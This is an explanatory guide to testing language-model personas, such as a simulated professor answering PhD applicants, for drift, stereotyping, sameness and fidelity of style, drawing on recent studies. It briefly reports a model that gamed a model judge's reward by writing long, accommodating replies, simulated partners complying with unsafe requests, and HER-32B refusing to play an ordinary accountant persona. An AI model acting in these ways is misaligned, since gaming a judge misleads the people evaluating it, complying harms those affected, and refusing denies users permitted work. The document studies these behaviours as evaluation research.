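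Even a judge that is given the real reply can reward the wrong thing. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model to predict the next message in everyday dialogues written by people. In one version, a model judge rewarded replies that matched the meaning of the real reply and included all its information. In another, training made the real replies more probable. They then measured the probability each model assigned to real replies not used in training, and asked two people to choose between real and generated replies.

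| Training | Perplexity of real replies (lower is better) | Generated reply preferred to the real one |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 35 | 36.5% |
| Judge's reward | 81 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning before the reply | about 27,000 | 0% |
| Real replies | 6 | 47.3% |
| Real replies, with reasoning before the reply | 3.5 | 49.8% |

The perplexities are calculated from the average log probabilities in the paper. The judge's scores rose throughout training while the replies became less human. The model had learned to write long, accommodating messages with unnecessary detail because they were likely to contain whatever the judge rewarded. Reasoning made this worse when the model was trained on the judge's scores but helped when it learned from real replies. The experiment used one small model and short dialogues, so the exact numbers won't carry over to academic letters.

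### Changing one's mind

It is harder to test whether a persona changes its mind as a real person would, because researchers have to record what real people thought before and after reading the same arguments. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recorded this for 391 people in the UK in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. Each person rated their agreement with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated their agreement again.

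Six models simulated each participant individually. Each model received the person's initial opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same comments, then predicted the person's final opinion. For five of the six, the predictions were not significantly too high or too low on average. Individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale.

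The models also made small changes of opinion more often than people, who more often kept their original opinion but tended to move further when they did change. Most of the models gave too many neutral answers. The models were also no better than chance at predicting which comments a participant would find convincing.

Pohl and colleagues then removed the demographic details, the personality scores or both from the personas given to three of the models, with no consistent effect. GPT-5 Mini's average error, for example, was 0.011 points with the full persona and −0.005 with both removed. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in these averages, so the details might still have helped with some individuals. Any such benefit was probably small, though, because almost none of these characteristics predicted how the real participants changed their minds.

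The initial opinion mattered much more. When the models had to infer it from the rest of the persona, all six produced an unrealistic spread of opinions and then also failed to predict the final opinions. In a simulation with many rounds, each round starts from the opinions the previous one produced, so these errors can build up.

The description of Dr. Holm should therefore state her initial view of the applicant and what would change it, since neither can be inferred from her age and job title. The small, frequent changes are a particular risk in a correspondence. If the model gives way slightly in every reply, a series of polite requests could turn her refusal into an offer without any new argument.

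### Writing to someone with more power

A professor has something the applicant wants, and this kind of inequality affects how people write. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether simulated people show the same effects. They ran conversations of up to 15 turns using 14 pairs of roles, including principal and teacher, department chair and professor, and lab director and technician.

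The expected patterns come from earlier research on people. People with more power use "we" more and "I" less, and those with less power adapt their wording more to the other person's. Speakers with authority are more persuasive, and people are more willing to carry out harmful requests from a superior. The table gives the results for three of the six models, with the higher-status figure first.

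| Higher status / lower status | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", "me" and "my", as a share of words | 0.77% / 1.15% | 2.02% / 2.08% | 0.23% / 0.23% |
| "We", "us" and "our", as a share of words | 3.71% / 3.15% | 4.07% / 3.91% | 0.79% / 0.80% |
| Features of wording adapted to the partner, out of 8 | 4.0 / 4.2 | 6.7 / 7.1 | 7.0 / 7.1 |
| Succeeded in persuading the partner | 18.2% / 15.7% | 26.6% / 20.5% | 30.9% / 25.0% |
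| Partner complied with the speaker's unsafe request | 7.4% / 5.2% | 9.0% / 7.0% | 11.5% / 8.1% |

Four of the six models reproduced the pronoun pattern, most clearly GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. In the four open models, both speakers adapted their wording strongly, but the lower-status speaker did not adapt significantly more than the higher-status one, so the inequality seen in humans was mostly missing. Higher-status speakers were more persuasive in all six models and got more compliance with unsafe requests, though the differences were only a few percentage points.

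Some of these effects changed during the conversation. GPT-5's difference in using "I" shrank from 0.52 percentage points at turn 5 to 0.40 at turn 15, while its difference in using "we" grew slightly. Persuasion and compliance became a little less frequent. Llama and Qwen increasingly adapted their wording to each other, which could make two correspondents sound more and more alike.

The study compares only the direction of each effect with earlier human research and had no people do the same tasks, so it can't show whether the effects are the right size. The effects also depend heavily on instructions. When the prompt described the authority effect and asked the model not to show it, GPT-5's success rate at persuading fell below 2% for both speakers, so the instruction removed nearly all persuasion along with the advantage of rank.

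These results suggest checking whether a simulated applicant gives in too easily because a professor is writing to him. A real applicant might accept a criticism of his sampling plan but still defend his choice of topic.

### Checking a ten-message exchange

Drift can appear within ten messages. In the study by Leins and colleagues, the fitted rates for conversations without intervention imply that the student had lost about eight of 27.5 points by message 8. The procedure below tests Dr. Holm in an exchange where the student writes the odd-numbered messages and she writes the even-numbered ones. Some of its questions follow *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026), which tested a simulated counselling client with questions the client's description didn't answer, reworded versions of earlier questions, and irrelevant or rude messages.

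Before starting, the builder needs the description and an empty log. After each of her replies, someone adds every new fact and commitment to the log, with the number of the message. The student's messages then test different things:

| Student's message | What a faithful reply does | Record to check against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Asks for a PhD place and must start in January | Turns him down because of the date | Description |
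| 3. Asks when her PhD student started, and which kind of neural network to use | Gives a plausible date, and leaves the network to her collaborators | Description; the date goes into the log |
| 5. Can now start in September, and attaches some code | Reconsiders, without promising a place | Message 2 and the new information |
| 7. Asks for a firm promise, with no new argument | Repeats that a committee decides | Description and log |
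| 9. Asks how far along her PhD student is | Gives an answer that fits the start date | The whole log, read together |

The question about the PhD student can expose contradictions between replies. If Dr. Holm writes in message 4 that her student started last autumn and in message 10 that he is finishing his thesis, the two replies conflict, even if each sounds plausible by itself.

The builder should also run a second version in which message 5 contains no news. If she reconsiders in both versions, she is probably giving way to persistence. If she refuses in both, she is too rigid, though judging by a consistency score alone would favour this behaviour.

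After messages 2, 6 and 10, the builder can copy the exchange and, in the copy only, ask the persona a few fixed questions, such as how many students she can fund and whether she intends to take this one. A persona's answers can stay stable while its behaviour changes, so a reader who hasn't seen the description should also rate her letters, in random order, for length, warmth and willingness to help.

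Prepared messages make runs comparable, but they may hide drift, as they did in the scripted conversations with the ADHD students. In about half of the runs, a person or another model should therefore play the applicant and write freely. The builder should check both sides of those runs for swapped roles.

One exchange is too few to test a persona. If a fault occurs in 10% of exchanges, 20 independent runs have an 88% chance of showing it at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). The builder shouldn't demand perfection, since the real people interviewed by Kim and colleagues contradicted themselves in about 6% of their answers. A persona's mistake about when her student started matters less than a false statement about whether she has a place to offer.

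## Checking for stereotypes and sameness

Testing personas one at a time can't show whether they are realistic as a set. Suppose a builder simulates forty professors from different countries and disciplines and sends them the same email. Each reply may be plausible by itself, but the forty together may be far more alike, or far more typical of their countries, than real replies would be. Three faults can cause this.

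| Fault | Example among simulated professors | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature: the simulation exaggerates a group label | A professor from Nigeria brings up Nigeria in a letter about drainage | Replies with and without the label, then replies from real members of the group |
| Flattening: members of one group come out alike | Every philosopher is abstract and slow to commit | Variation within the simulated group and within the real one |
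| Persona collapse: people with different descriptions answer alike | A harried engineer and a patient historian send nearly the same letter | Variation across all the personas and across real people |

A simulation can have some of these faults without the others. If it made every engineer blunt and every historian gentle, it would exaggerate both disciplines and flatten the variation within each, but the population as a whole would not have collapsed, because engineers would still differ from historians.

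### Measuring caricature

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) presents an early method that needs no human data. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 online comments for each combination of a persona and a topic, such as a non-binary person on computers and electronics. GPT-4 also wrote comments on the same topic as an unspecified "person", and comments as the persona with no topic.

A classifier then tries to tell the persona's comments from the unspecified person's. If it does no better than chance, the label has made no detectable difference, so there is no caricature. If it succeeds, the next step is to find out whether the comments are about the topic or about the group. The researchers pick out the words that distinguish the persona's topic-free comments from the unspecified person's comments on the topic, and use them to build a scale between the two. The caricature score is

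(s₁ − s₀) / (s₂ − s₀),

where s₀ is the average position of the unspecified person's comments on the topic, s₁ that of the persona's comments on the topic, and s₂ that of the persona's topic-free comments. A score of 0 means that the persona writes about computers as anyone would. A score of 1 means that the comments read like what the model writes when it has only the label to go on.

Broad topics such as health led to more caricature than specific questions. This is mildly encouraging for academic letters, since an email about forty water-level sensors gives a model more to write about than a request to introduce itself. In the forum comments, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores.

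The score compares the model only with itself, so it can miss a stereotype. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman with no topic given, one comment praised a new vacuum cleaner for making her cleaning routine easier, yet the female personas had low caricature scores. The score also can't show whether, or by how much, real members of a group would write differently from other people.

### Comparing personas with members of the group

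Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, added a comparison with human answers. They collected free-text answers from 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions from the perspective of each identity.

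This design can detect what the researchers call misportrayal, where a persona sounds more like an outsider's imitation of a group than like its members. For example, GPT-4's answer about immigration as a person with impaired vision was that they might see the issue differently because they could not fully see the crowds at the border. The researchers used six measures of similarity for each of the four models. On what it is like to have a given identity in America, the personas' answers were significantly closer to the imitations than to members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the effect persisted for the last two groups but mostly disappeared for White people. It did not appear in judgments of whether a message was toxic, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

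Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text seldom states who wrote it. A phrase like "a blind person" occurs mostly in text about blind people, and sighted people wrote much of that text. If this explanation is right, a professor whose description mentions a disability is at particular risk of bringing it up in every letter.

Flattening was more general, with all four models giving less varied answers than real members of the same group on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the free-text answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell into only three. The likely cause is that training rewards a model for producing probable text, and the most probable answer for a group doesn't capture the range of answers its members give.

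These models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same problem. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American political surveys. The table shows the simulated results divided by the human ones, so 1 would be a perfect match.

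| Simulated result ÷ human result | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of variation that party explains | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

The ranges cover three surveys, but GPT-6.1 Sol took only one. It was the strongest of the three models but the least realistic. The procedure may partly explain its lower realism, because it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, while the other two models answered them separately. All three models also linked opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, too closely. Real people's opinions are less consistent, particularly among those who rarely follow politics.

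### Many descriptions, few answers

The models in these studies received short descriptions. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a longer list of attributes would restore the missing variety. They gave each persona 26 attributes, including occupation, religion, income, hobbies, medical history and five personality traits. They generated 2,000 random combinations, removed impossible ones such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144. Eight models played every persona in a 44-question personality test, 131 moral dilemmas and three self-introductions. The researchers compared the personality test results with the answers of 2,058 real Americans.

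One of their measures, coverage, is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby. Treat each person's 44 answers as a point in space. Around each real person j, draw a sphere that reaches as far as their k-th nearest real neighbour, at distance rⱼ. Then

coverage = (number of real people with at least one persona within rⱼ) / (number of real people).

Suppose three people score 1, 2 and 4 on a single question, and k is 1. Their spheres have radii of 1, 1 and 2. If every persona scores 1.5, the personas lie within the spheres of the first two people but not the third, so coverage is two-thirds.

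Another measure is the effective number of answers, which is how many of the options a population really uses. If p_c is the share choosing option c,

E = 1 / Σ p_c².

If 80 of 100 personas choose one option and 20 choose another, E is 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 1.47. E is 1 when everyone agrees and 2 when two options are equally popular, so this population is slightly closer to unanimity than to an even split. With five options, E can be as high as 5, when all five are equally popular.

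The last two columns of the table concern the personality traits in each description, which were set to low, neutral or high. "Traits followed" is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the persona's test score. The gap is the difference in average score between the high and low personas, divided by the standard deviation within those groups.

| Personality test | Coverage | Effective answers (of 5) | Traits followed | Gap, high to low |
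|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 3.69 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.98 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 3.02 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 2.35 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 3.58 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 4.49 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

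Human coverage is 1.00 because the sample is compared with itself. A second sample of people would score a little lower, but still no model came close. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly helped.

No single column is enough to judge a model. MiniMax-M2-Her used the five options more evenly than people do, but its personas gave combinations of answers that almost no real person gave. In seven of the eight models, the personas also formed tighter clusters than people did. By one measure, neighbouring people differed in 14.4 independent ways, while neighbouring personas from those seven models differed in between 4.6 and 7.3.

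Results on one task are also a poor guide to results on another, so a builder who needs varied letters has to test the model on letters. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers in the personality test, yet it gave the most varied answers to the moral dilemmas, with an effective number of 4.27. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage in the personality test but the least varied moral judgements, with an effective number of 1.20.

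Of the three tasks, the self-introductions are the most like a letter. On average, 89% of them revealed the persona's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% revealed the age and 23% the social class. These figures come from keyword matching, so the count may have missed some ways of conveying class. One model, HER-32B, refused to introduce an accountant partly because high neuroticism and low agreeableness might not suit "a stable accounting career". The researchers had kept the profile because such accountants exist.

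The study has some weaknesses as a comparison with people. The personas came from several countries but the human sample came from only one, and nobody matched the two groups person by person. Most of the models are open-weight and modest in size, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and none is a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The results from Bang and colleagues are a reason not to expect a stronger model to solve the problem.

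### Following the description against keeping people different

The five models that followed the assigned traits most closely (above 0.9 in the table) also produced the widest gaps between high and low personas, from 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with differences between groups of real people, which are usually between 0.1 and 0.5 and count as huge at 2. But those groups, such as men and women, weren't selected for being high or low in the trait itself, so the comparison overstates how much the models exaggerate. If you sort real people into thirds by their scores on a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, the top and bottom thirds differ by about 4.1 standard deviations. The five models' gaps are still roughly two to three times that, so the models did exaggerate. Nearly all the personas described as highly extraverted scored about as high on extraversion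 as the test allows.

Ignoring the persona description doesn't solve the problem. MiniMax-M2-Her followed the traits least and also had the worst coverage. In its self-introductions, only 17% of the variation in features such as length and hedging came from differences between personas, while the other 83% came from differences among three attempts at the same persona.

Extra training for role-play narrowed the simulated population in both pipelines studied. In one, coverage fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for CoSER-Llama-8B, a version trained on literary characters. In the other, it fell from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 after training on role-play examples, and to 0.38 for HER-32B, which also had reinforcement learning. The middle step is an approximation, because HER-32B's developers had not released the model from that stage and the researchers trained a substitute. Two pipelines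 are too few to establish that all such training has this effect, but a model advertised for role-play needs the same checks as any other.

The conflict also arises when the aim is to predict individuals. When most people's answers lie near the average, a simulation that gives everyone the average answer is fairly accurate about each person but has no variety. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that such changes can make the overall distribution of answers less realistic. Richer descriptions may not solve the problem, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that they fail to make simulations faithful to individuals. A builder should decide in advance whether accuracy about individuals or a realistic distribution matters more. Individual accuracy is probably more important for rehearsing with one professor, while the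 distribution matters more for estimating how forty professors would respond to a new admissions policy.

### How models portray academics

The most direct audit of simulated academics, *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025), compares their philosophical views with those of real academics. It used a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 then answered as each participant. For a physicist, the prompt gave the field, the years of research experience and whether the work was theoretical or experimental, basic or applied. For a philosopher, it gave the person's stated position in the debate.

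The average ratings of real and simulated academics were close, differing by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the real academics' ratings varied more, with a standard deviation 14.7 points larger for physicists and 12.2 points larger for philosophers. Real people's ratings were often scattered over the whole scale or crowded towards one end, while the simulated ratings clustered around a middle value. The simulated academics were also more coherent, because unlike real academics they seldom agreed with statements from opposing positions.

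The simulated answers were too uniform, but they did not exaggerate the difference between the groups. Real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers on belief that science describes reality, while simulated physicists scored only 2.3 points higher than simulated philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera argue that a judge would probably fail to tell the real and simulated populations apart. That seems doubtful if the judge could see all the answers together, since the simulated ones vary noticeably less. Newer models did no better on the averages. For physicists, the simulated average was off by 8.6 points with GPT-4 and 8.5 with GPT-5 nano. Bang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Shi and Haupt in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions were again too closely related.

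Other audits examine the people a model invents when nobody specifies gender or ethnicity. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of American workers in 41 occupations and compared them with official labour statistics. The occupations include biologists, chemists and engineers, though apparently not professors. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every worker the same gender, while GPT-4 gave 99% of workers the same gender and Gemini 89%.

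The models sometimes reversed the gender stereotype. Women are 15% of American engineers but were 78% of the engineers Gemini generated, and three of the four models made most chemists women, though the real share is 36%. Ethnicity was also far off in places, with the Asian share of Mistral's biologists 87 percentage points too high.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A uniform shift raises or lowers a group's share across occupations, while exaggeration widens existing differences between occupations. Averaged over all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 points too low and the share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high. The models also exaggerated existing patterns, so that almost all housekeepers, for example, were Hispanic. Correcting only the overall totals would leave this exaggeration in place.

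The language of the prompt matters too. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) had models produce names for people in various academic disciplines. Persian prompts led to fewer female names than English ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave no female names in engineering or business. According to the paper, women make up about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran.

Leaving gender out of the text does not guarantee neutral results. In *From job titles to jawlines* (2025), researchers removed the names from academics' CVs, had GPT-4 turn each CV into a description, and had an image generator draw the person. GPT-4 used neutral words such as "individual", but the pictures were mostly of White men in formal clothes and glasses who looked kind and approachable. These findings are preliminary and concern images, but simulated letters show a similar kindness.

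As a counterexample, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined who wrote the papers that three models recommended and found no significant difference from the real mix by gender, race or country. A model has less freedom when naming existing papers than when inventing a person, which may explain the result. For a simulated department, it is better to take the mix of people from staff records or statistics than to ask a model for "ten professors".

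### Whether a label changes what the persona can do

A stereotype can also affect the quality of a persona's work. Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues drew attention to this in *Bias Runs Deep* (2024), on implicit biases in how models reason when given a persona. *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* (2025) had models play weak and strong mathematics students and found signs of bias related to race and ethnicity, although the researchers had tried to keep stereotypes out of their prompts.

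Demographic labels also affect emotional tone. AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, had four small commercial and open models react to news headlines as people of different races, genders and ages. The models attributed more negative emotions to Black personas than to White ones in 82 of the 84 comparisons where the difference was statistically significant, even for headlines unrelated to race. Telling the models whether a headline was true greatly changed the emotions but did not remove the disparity.

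To test for such effects in letters, a builder can keep Dr. Holm's description fixed, change only her name or country, and have someone who doesn't know which version is which rate the replies for accuracy, length and warmth. The test needs more than one name per group. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that even a favourite colour can change a model's performance, so a difference between two names may have nothing to do with the groups they suggest. With ten names per group, the builder can check whether the groups differ by more than the names within a group do.

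### When a difference between groups is real

Some differences between simulated groups are accurate, and a simulation without them would be wrong. For example, physicists believe more firmly than philosophers that science describes reality, and Democrats and Republicans disagree. But models sometimes erase real differences. In the US statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, men earned a median of $7,592 more than women in the same occupation, but the median gap was zero in three of the four models.

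A difference between personas is therefore not yet evidence of stereotyping. What decides the matter is how large the difference is compared with the variation inside each group, for real people and for simulated ones. For two groups of equal size whose averages differ by D, each with a standard deviation of s, the share of all variation that the group label explains is

R² = (D²/4) / (D²/4 + s²).

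Suppose real engineers answer applicants in 60 words on average and real historians in 80, with a standard deviation of 40 words in each discipline. With equal numbers of each, discipline explains 100/(100 + 1,600), or about 6%, of the variance in length. If a simulation matches both averages but has a standard deviation of only 10 words in each discipline, discipline explains 100/(100 + 100), or 50%. A reader could then often guess the discipline from the length of a simulated reply, although length is a poor guide to discipline in the real ones.

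If the gap between groups and the spread within them both match those of real people, the pattern is accurate, even if it looks stereotypical. If the gap matches but the spread is too small, the simulation is flattening the groups and needs more variety within each one, not a smaller difference between them. If the gap is too wide, the simulation is exaggerating the difference associated with the label. Real samples also differ by chance, so Bang and colleagues compared two separate groups of people too. The share of variation explained by party differed by at most 20% between those two groups, compared with at least 150% between people and models.

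Real people's answers can differ a surprising amount, even within one profession. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), six security experts gave widely varying answers to the same questions. Six people are too few to estimate the spread reliably, but their answers show that a single "expert view" would misrepresent them.

The right gender mix depends on what the simulation is for. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that labour statistics describe the workforce rather than an ideal. A simulation meant to predict how engineering departments respond should have as small a share of women as those departments do. A tool for students to practise writing to professors doesn't need to match that share, and its designer may prefer an even mix.

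### Testing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to remove the label from the description. If Dr. Holm's nationality doesn't affect her decisions, there is little reason to state it. Wang and colleagues found that when the aim was only to get a wide range of answers, personas without demographic labels did as well as or better than personas with them. In some models, even star signs produced a wide range. Where identity did matter, they replaced labels such as "Black woman" with names typical of the group. This often moved the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, but it helped less for White people and failed in some models.

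According to *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025), models fall back on a default persona when the prompt leaves something open, and the default differs from model to model. Models can also add a group label in response to other traits in the prompt. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that when the prompt asked for someone extremely high in psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness, several models made the person non-binary or LGBTQ+ far too often. A builder who removes a label should still read a sample of replies to see what the model has assumed instead.

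Adding individual detail can work better if the detail is relevant and doesn't come from the model's own habits. Li and colleagues showed that details a model invents can skew a whole population. Bang and colleagues instead drew details at random from a distribution they chose. They gave each persona a level of interest in politics, a set of personal values and some departures from their party's usual position, such as being somewhat more conservative on climate policy than most people with similar politics. Personas with little interest in politics departed from the party line more often. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match each party's totals in a separate sample of real respondents.

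The main measure was the error in the correlations between answers to different questions. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10 on this measure. On one survey with Qwen, the error was 1.65 with the added details and 2.15 with the best alternative at the same level of consistency. Adding hobbies and daily routines in the same format did not help, and the error was 2.10. Results with GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed because the model applied each departure to every question on the subject. Random details keep the personas in a group from all being typical of it, but they can't make a persona resemble any particular person.

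For professors, the equivalent would be a way they consistently differ from others in their field, such as being more willing than most engineers to take a student without programming experience. Each difference should concern something the letters will bring up.

The remaining remedy is to make the model's answers more random or to sample several replies. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At 1.4, the text was partly nonsensical and, by most measures, still less varied than human answers. Bang and colleagues found that randomness makes each persona inconsistent rather than making the personas differ from one another. When real people answered the same political questions ten days apart, they switched sides 8.1% of the time. Qwen's personas switched 14.9% to 18.1% of the time under the usual remedies, which included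 higher temperature, longer backstories and instructions to be diverse. With the stable departures, they switched 7.4% of the time.

Several replies from each persona are still useful for measurement, because they separate the two kinds of variety:

reliability = V_between / (V_between + V_within).

V_between is the variance between the personas' averages, and V_within is the average variance among one persona's own replies. Suppose forty professors each answer the same email five times. If their average lengths have a standard deviation of 30 words, and one professor's replies typically have a standard deviation of 60, the reliability is 900/(900 + 3,600), or 0.2. In a set of one reply from each professor, four-fifths of the variance in length would come from chance, and different professors would write the short replies if you ran the simulation again.

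## Checking whether the writing sounds like the person

A simulation of a real person has to meet a stricter standard than a simulated group, because readers who know her can compare it with her actual letters. Forty simulated professors could vary as much as forty real ones without any of them sounding like a particular professor. Model-written emails also tend to differ from human ones in ways that can obscure anyone's voice, so a builder should look for those differences first.

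### Tone in difficult emails

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which the player works in human resources and resolves awkward situations by email. In one of its five scenarios, a valued new engineer asks for a private office, which the company reserves for managers. The player has to refuse without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the recipient and also judges whether the email achieved its goal.

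The researchers analysed more than 600 emails, some written by people and some by models. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored them from 1 to 7 for formality and for empathy, meaning how much the writer tries to understand and help the recipient. Most of the models' emails were both formal and empathetic. People's emails varied more, and included casual, friendly ones as well as curt, dismissive ones.

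Qwen 3 30B also struggled to be curt on request. Nguyen and colleagues told it to rewrite model-written emails to score 1 for both formality and empathy. It failed when given only the instruction and did better when the prompt included curt human emails as examples. Even then, its curt emails were not much like people's. Adding the examples cut its perplexity on curt human emails from 39.0 to 10.8, but with the same examples its perplexity on curt emails by models was 2.4. This is one fairly small model, but the result supports putting curt writing samples in the prompt, as in Dr. Holm's description.

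GPT-4o judged 23.5% of people's emails successful, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, the best models. When models rewrote people's emails, the tone became more formal and empathetic, and the success rate usually rose. However, these success rates come from a model's judgments, not real employees' reactions. When the researchers compared ten model judges, the weaker ones favored blunter emails, such as one reminding the engineer that he now earns more than in his old job. Stronger models judged that approach unfavorably. Some of the curt emails came from players annoyed at failing repeatedly, so people may write fewer of them at work.

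A faithful simulation writes the email the person would have sent, mistakes included, so a more effective email can be less faithful. If people manage a tactful refusal about one time in four, a simulation that manages it half the time misrepresents them. Matching people's success rate isn't enough for fidelity either. GPT-4o's own emails succeeded 22% of the time, almost exactly the human rate, but if they had the formal, empathetic tone typical of models, they probably failed for different reasons than people's emails did.

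Suppose Dr. Holm would write "I'm not taking anyone this year, sorry", and the model instead writes a paragraph of regret followed by three suggestions. Dr. Holm would never send the longer reply, even though most applicants would probably prefer it.

### Comparing simulated replies with real ones

Tone scores measure average differences between emails, so they can't show whether a model can tell which writer would be brief and which would be polite. Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Real or Robotic?* with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between people and a chatbot. They gave nine open models a person's first message and the chatbot's answer, then asked each model to write the person's next message or predict that the person would stop there.

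The researchers compared real and simulated messages on 21 measures covering vocabulary, grammar, meaning and style. For simple measures such as length, they calculated the correlation between the real and simulated values across conversations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the length of the simulated messages increased in exact proportion to the length of the real ones. The correlations were generally low, and the wording of the prompt affected them more than the choice of model. Results were similar in English, Chinese and Russian.

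Correlations may be low because a stranger's next message is hard to predict. Twelve of the researchers tried the same task and wrote 1,273 messages. They matched the real messages better than the models did on grammar, but no better on vocabulary, meaning or style.

The models failed most clearly at deciding when to stop. In the 2,000 English conversations used for the main test, 62% of people stopped after the chatbot's first answer. The models kept writing between 87.1% and 98.6% of the time.

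Ivey and colleagues also found that models were better at simulating people whose writing resembled the model's own. A professor who writes long, polished emails may therefore be easy to simulate, and a successful test on her would be little evidence that the model can simulate a colleague who answers in fragments.

However, correlation can miss the kind of general shift that Nguyen and colleagues found. Suppose three real replies have 10, 20 and 40 words, and the simulated ones have 110, 120 and 140. The correlation is 1, although every simulated reply is 100 words too long. A builder should therefore also report the average difference.

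### Counting features of style

*Back in Style* tested simulated customers without real replies or a model judge. A linguist gave each of eight customers a target level, from none to high, for features such as hedging, questions, filler words and capital letters. A program then counted these features in the customer's messages and checked whether the customers came out in the intended order. Leaving ties aside, the score for one feature is

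τ = (C − D) / (C + D),

where C is the number of pairs of customers in the intended order and D is the number in the reverse order. It is 1 if every pair is right and 0 if the order is no better than random.

When the prompt described customers with adjectives and example phrases, GPT-5 mini scored 0.15 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.24. They scored 0.57 and 0.63 when the prompt gave target levels and rules against behaving like an assistant. The Gemini models stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. Across models, the largest gains were in features that assistants normally avoid, such as internet abbreviations and words in capitals, while politeness hardly changed.

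The study also compared conversations by their short sequences of characters, a technique from authorship analysis. It measured how often two conversations by the same customer were more alike than two by different customers. Chance is 50%, and the best result, from Claude Opus 5, was 67%. Customers whose style consisted mainly of leaving things out, such as a busy multitasker, remained hard to tell from the others. Dr. Holm's style also depends largely on what she leaves out. Longer conversations were easier to tell apart, so a builder should pool many of her letters before applying this test.

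The three approaches detect different faults:

| Method | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A model scores tone (Nguyen and colleagues) | Emails that are generally too warm or too formal | Habits outside the chosen scales, and errors caused by the scoring model's own preferences |
| Correlation with real replies (Ivey and colleagues) | Failure to follow differences between real writers | A shift that affects every reply equally |
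| Counts against a specification (*Back in Style*) | The particular feature that the model gets wrong | A specification that doesn't fit the person, and features used in unnatural places |

Counts are repeatable and aren't affected by a model judge's bias toward polished writing. But writing can match the target rates and still sound wrong. Some simulated customers reached their target for filler words by starting sentences with "um", and their target for politeness by repeating "Thank you so much!" For a real professor, the builder could take the target rates from her old emails, then have someone read the letters for tics like these.

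### Asking people who know the writer

Measurements cannot establish that a letter would convince the person's friends or colleagues. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simulation could convince people who know the person, using about ten years of one volunteer's private messages. The volunteer and five versions of a simulation answered 60 questions. Half were everyday chat, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked about opinions and preferences.

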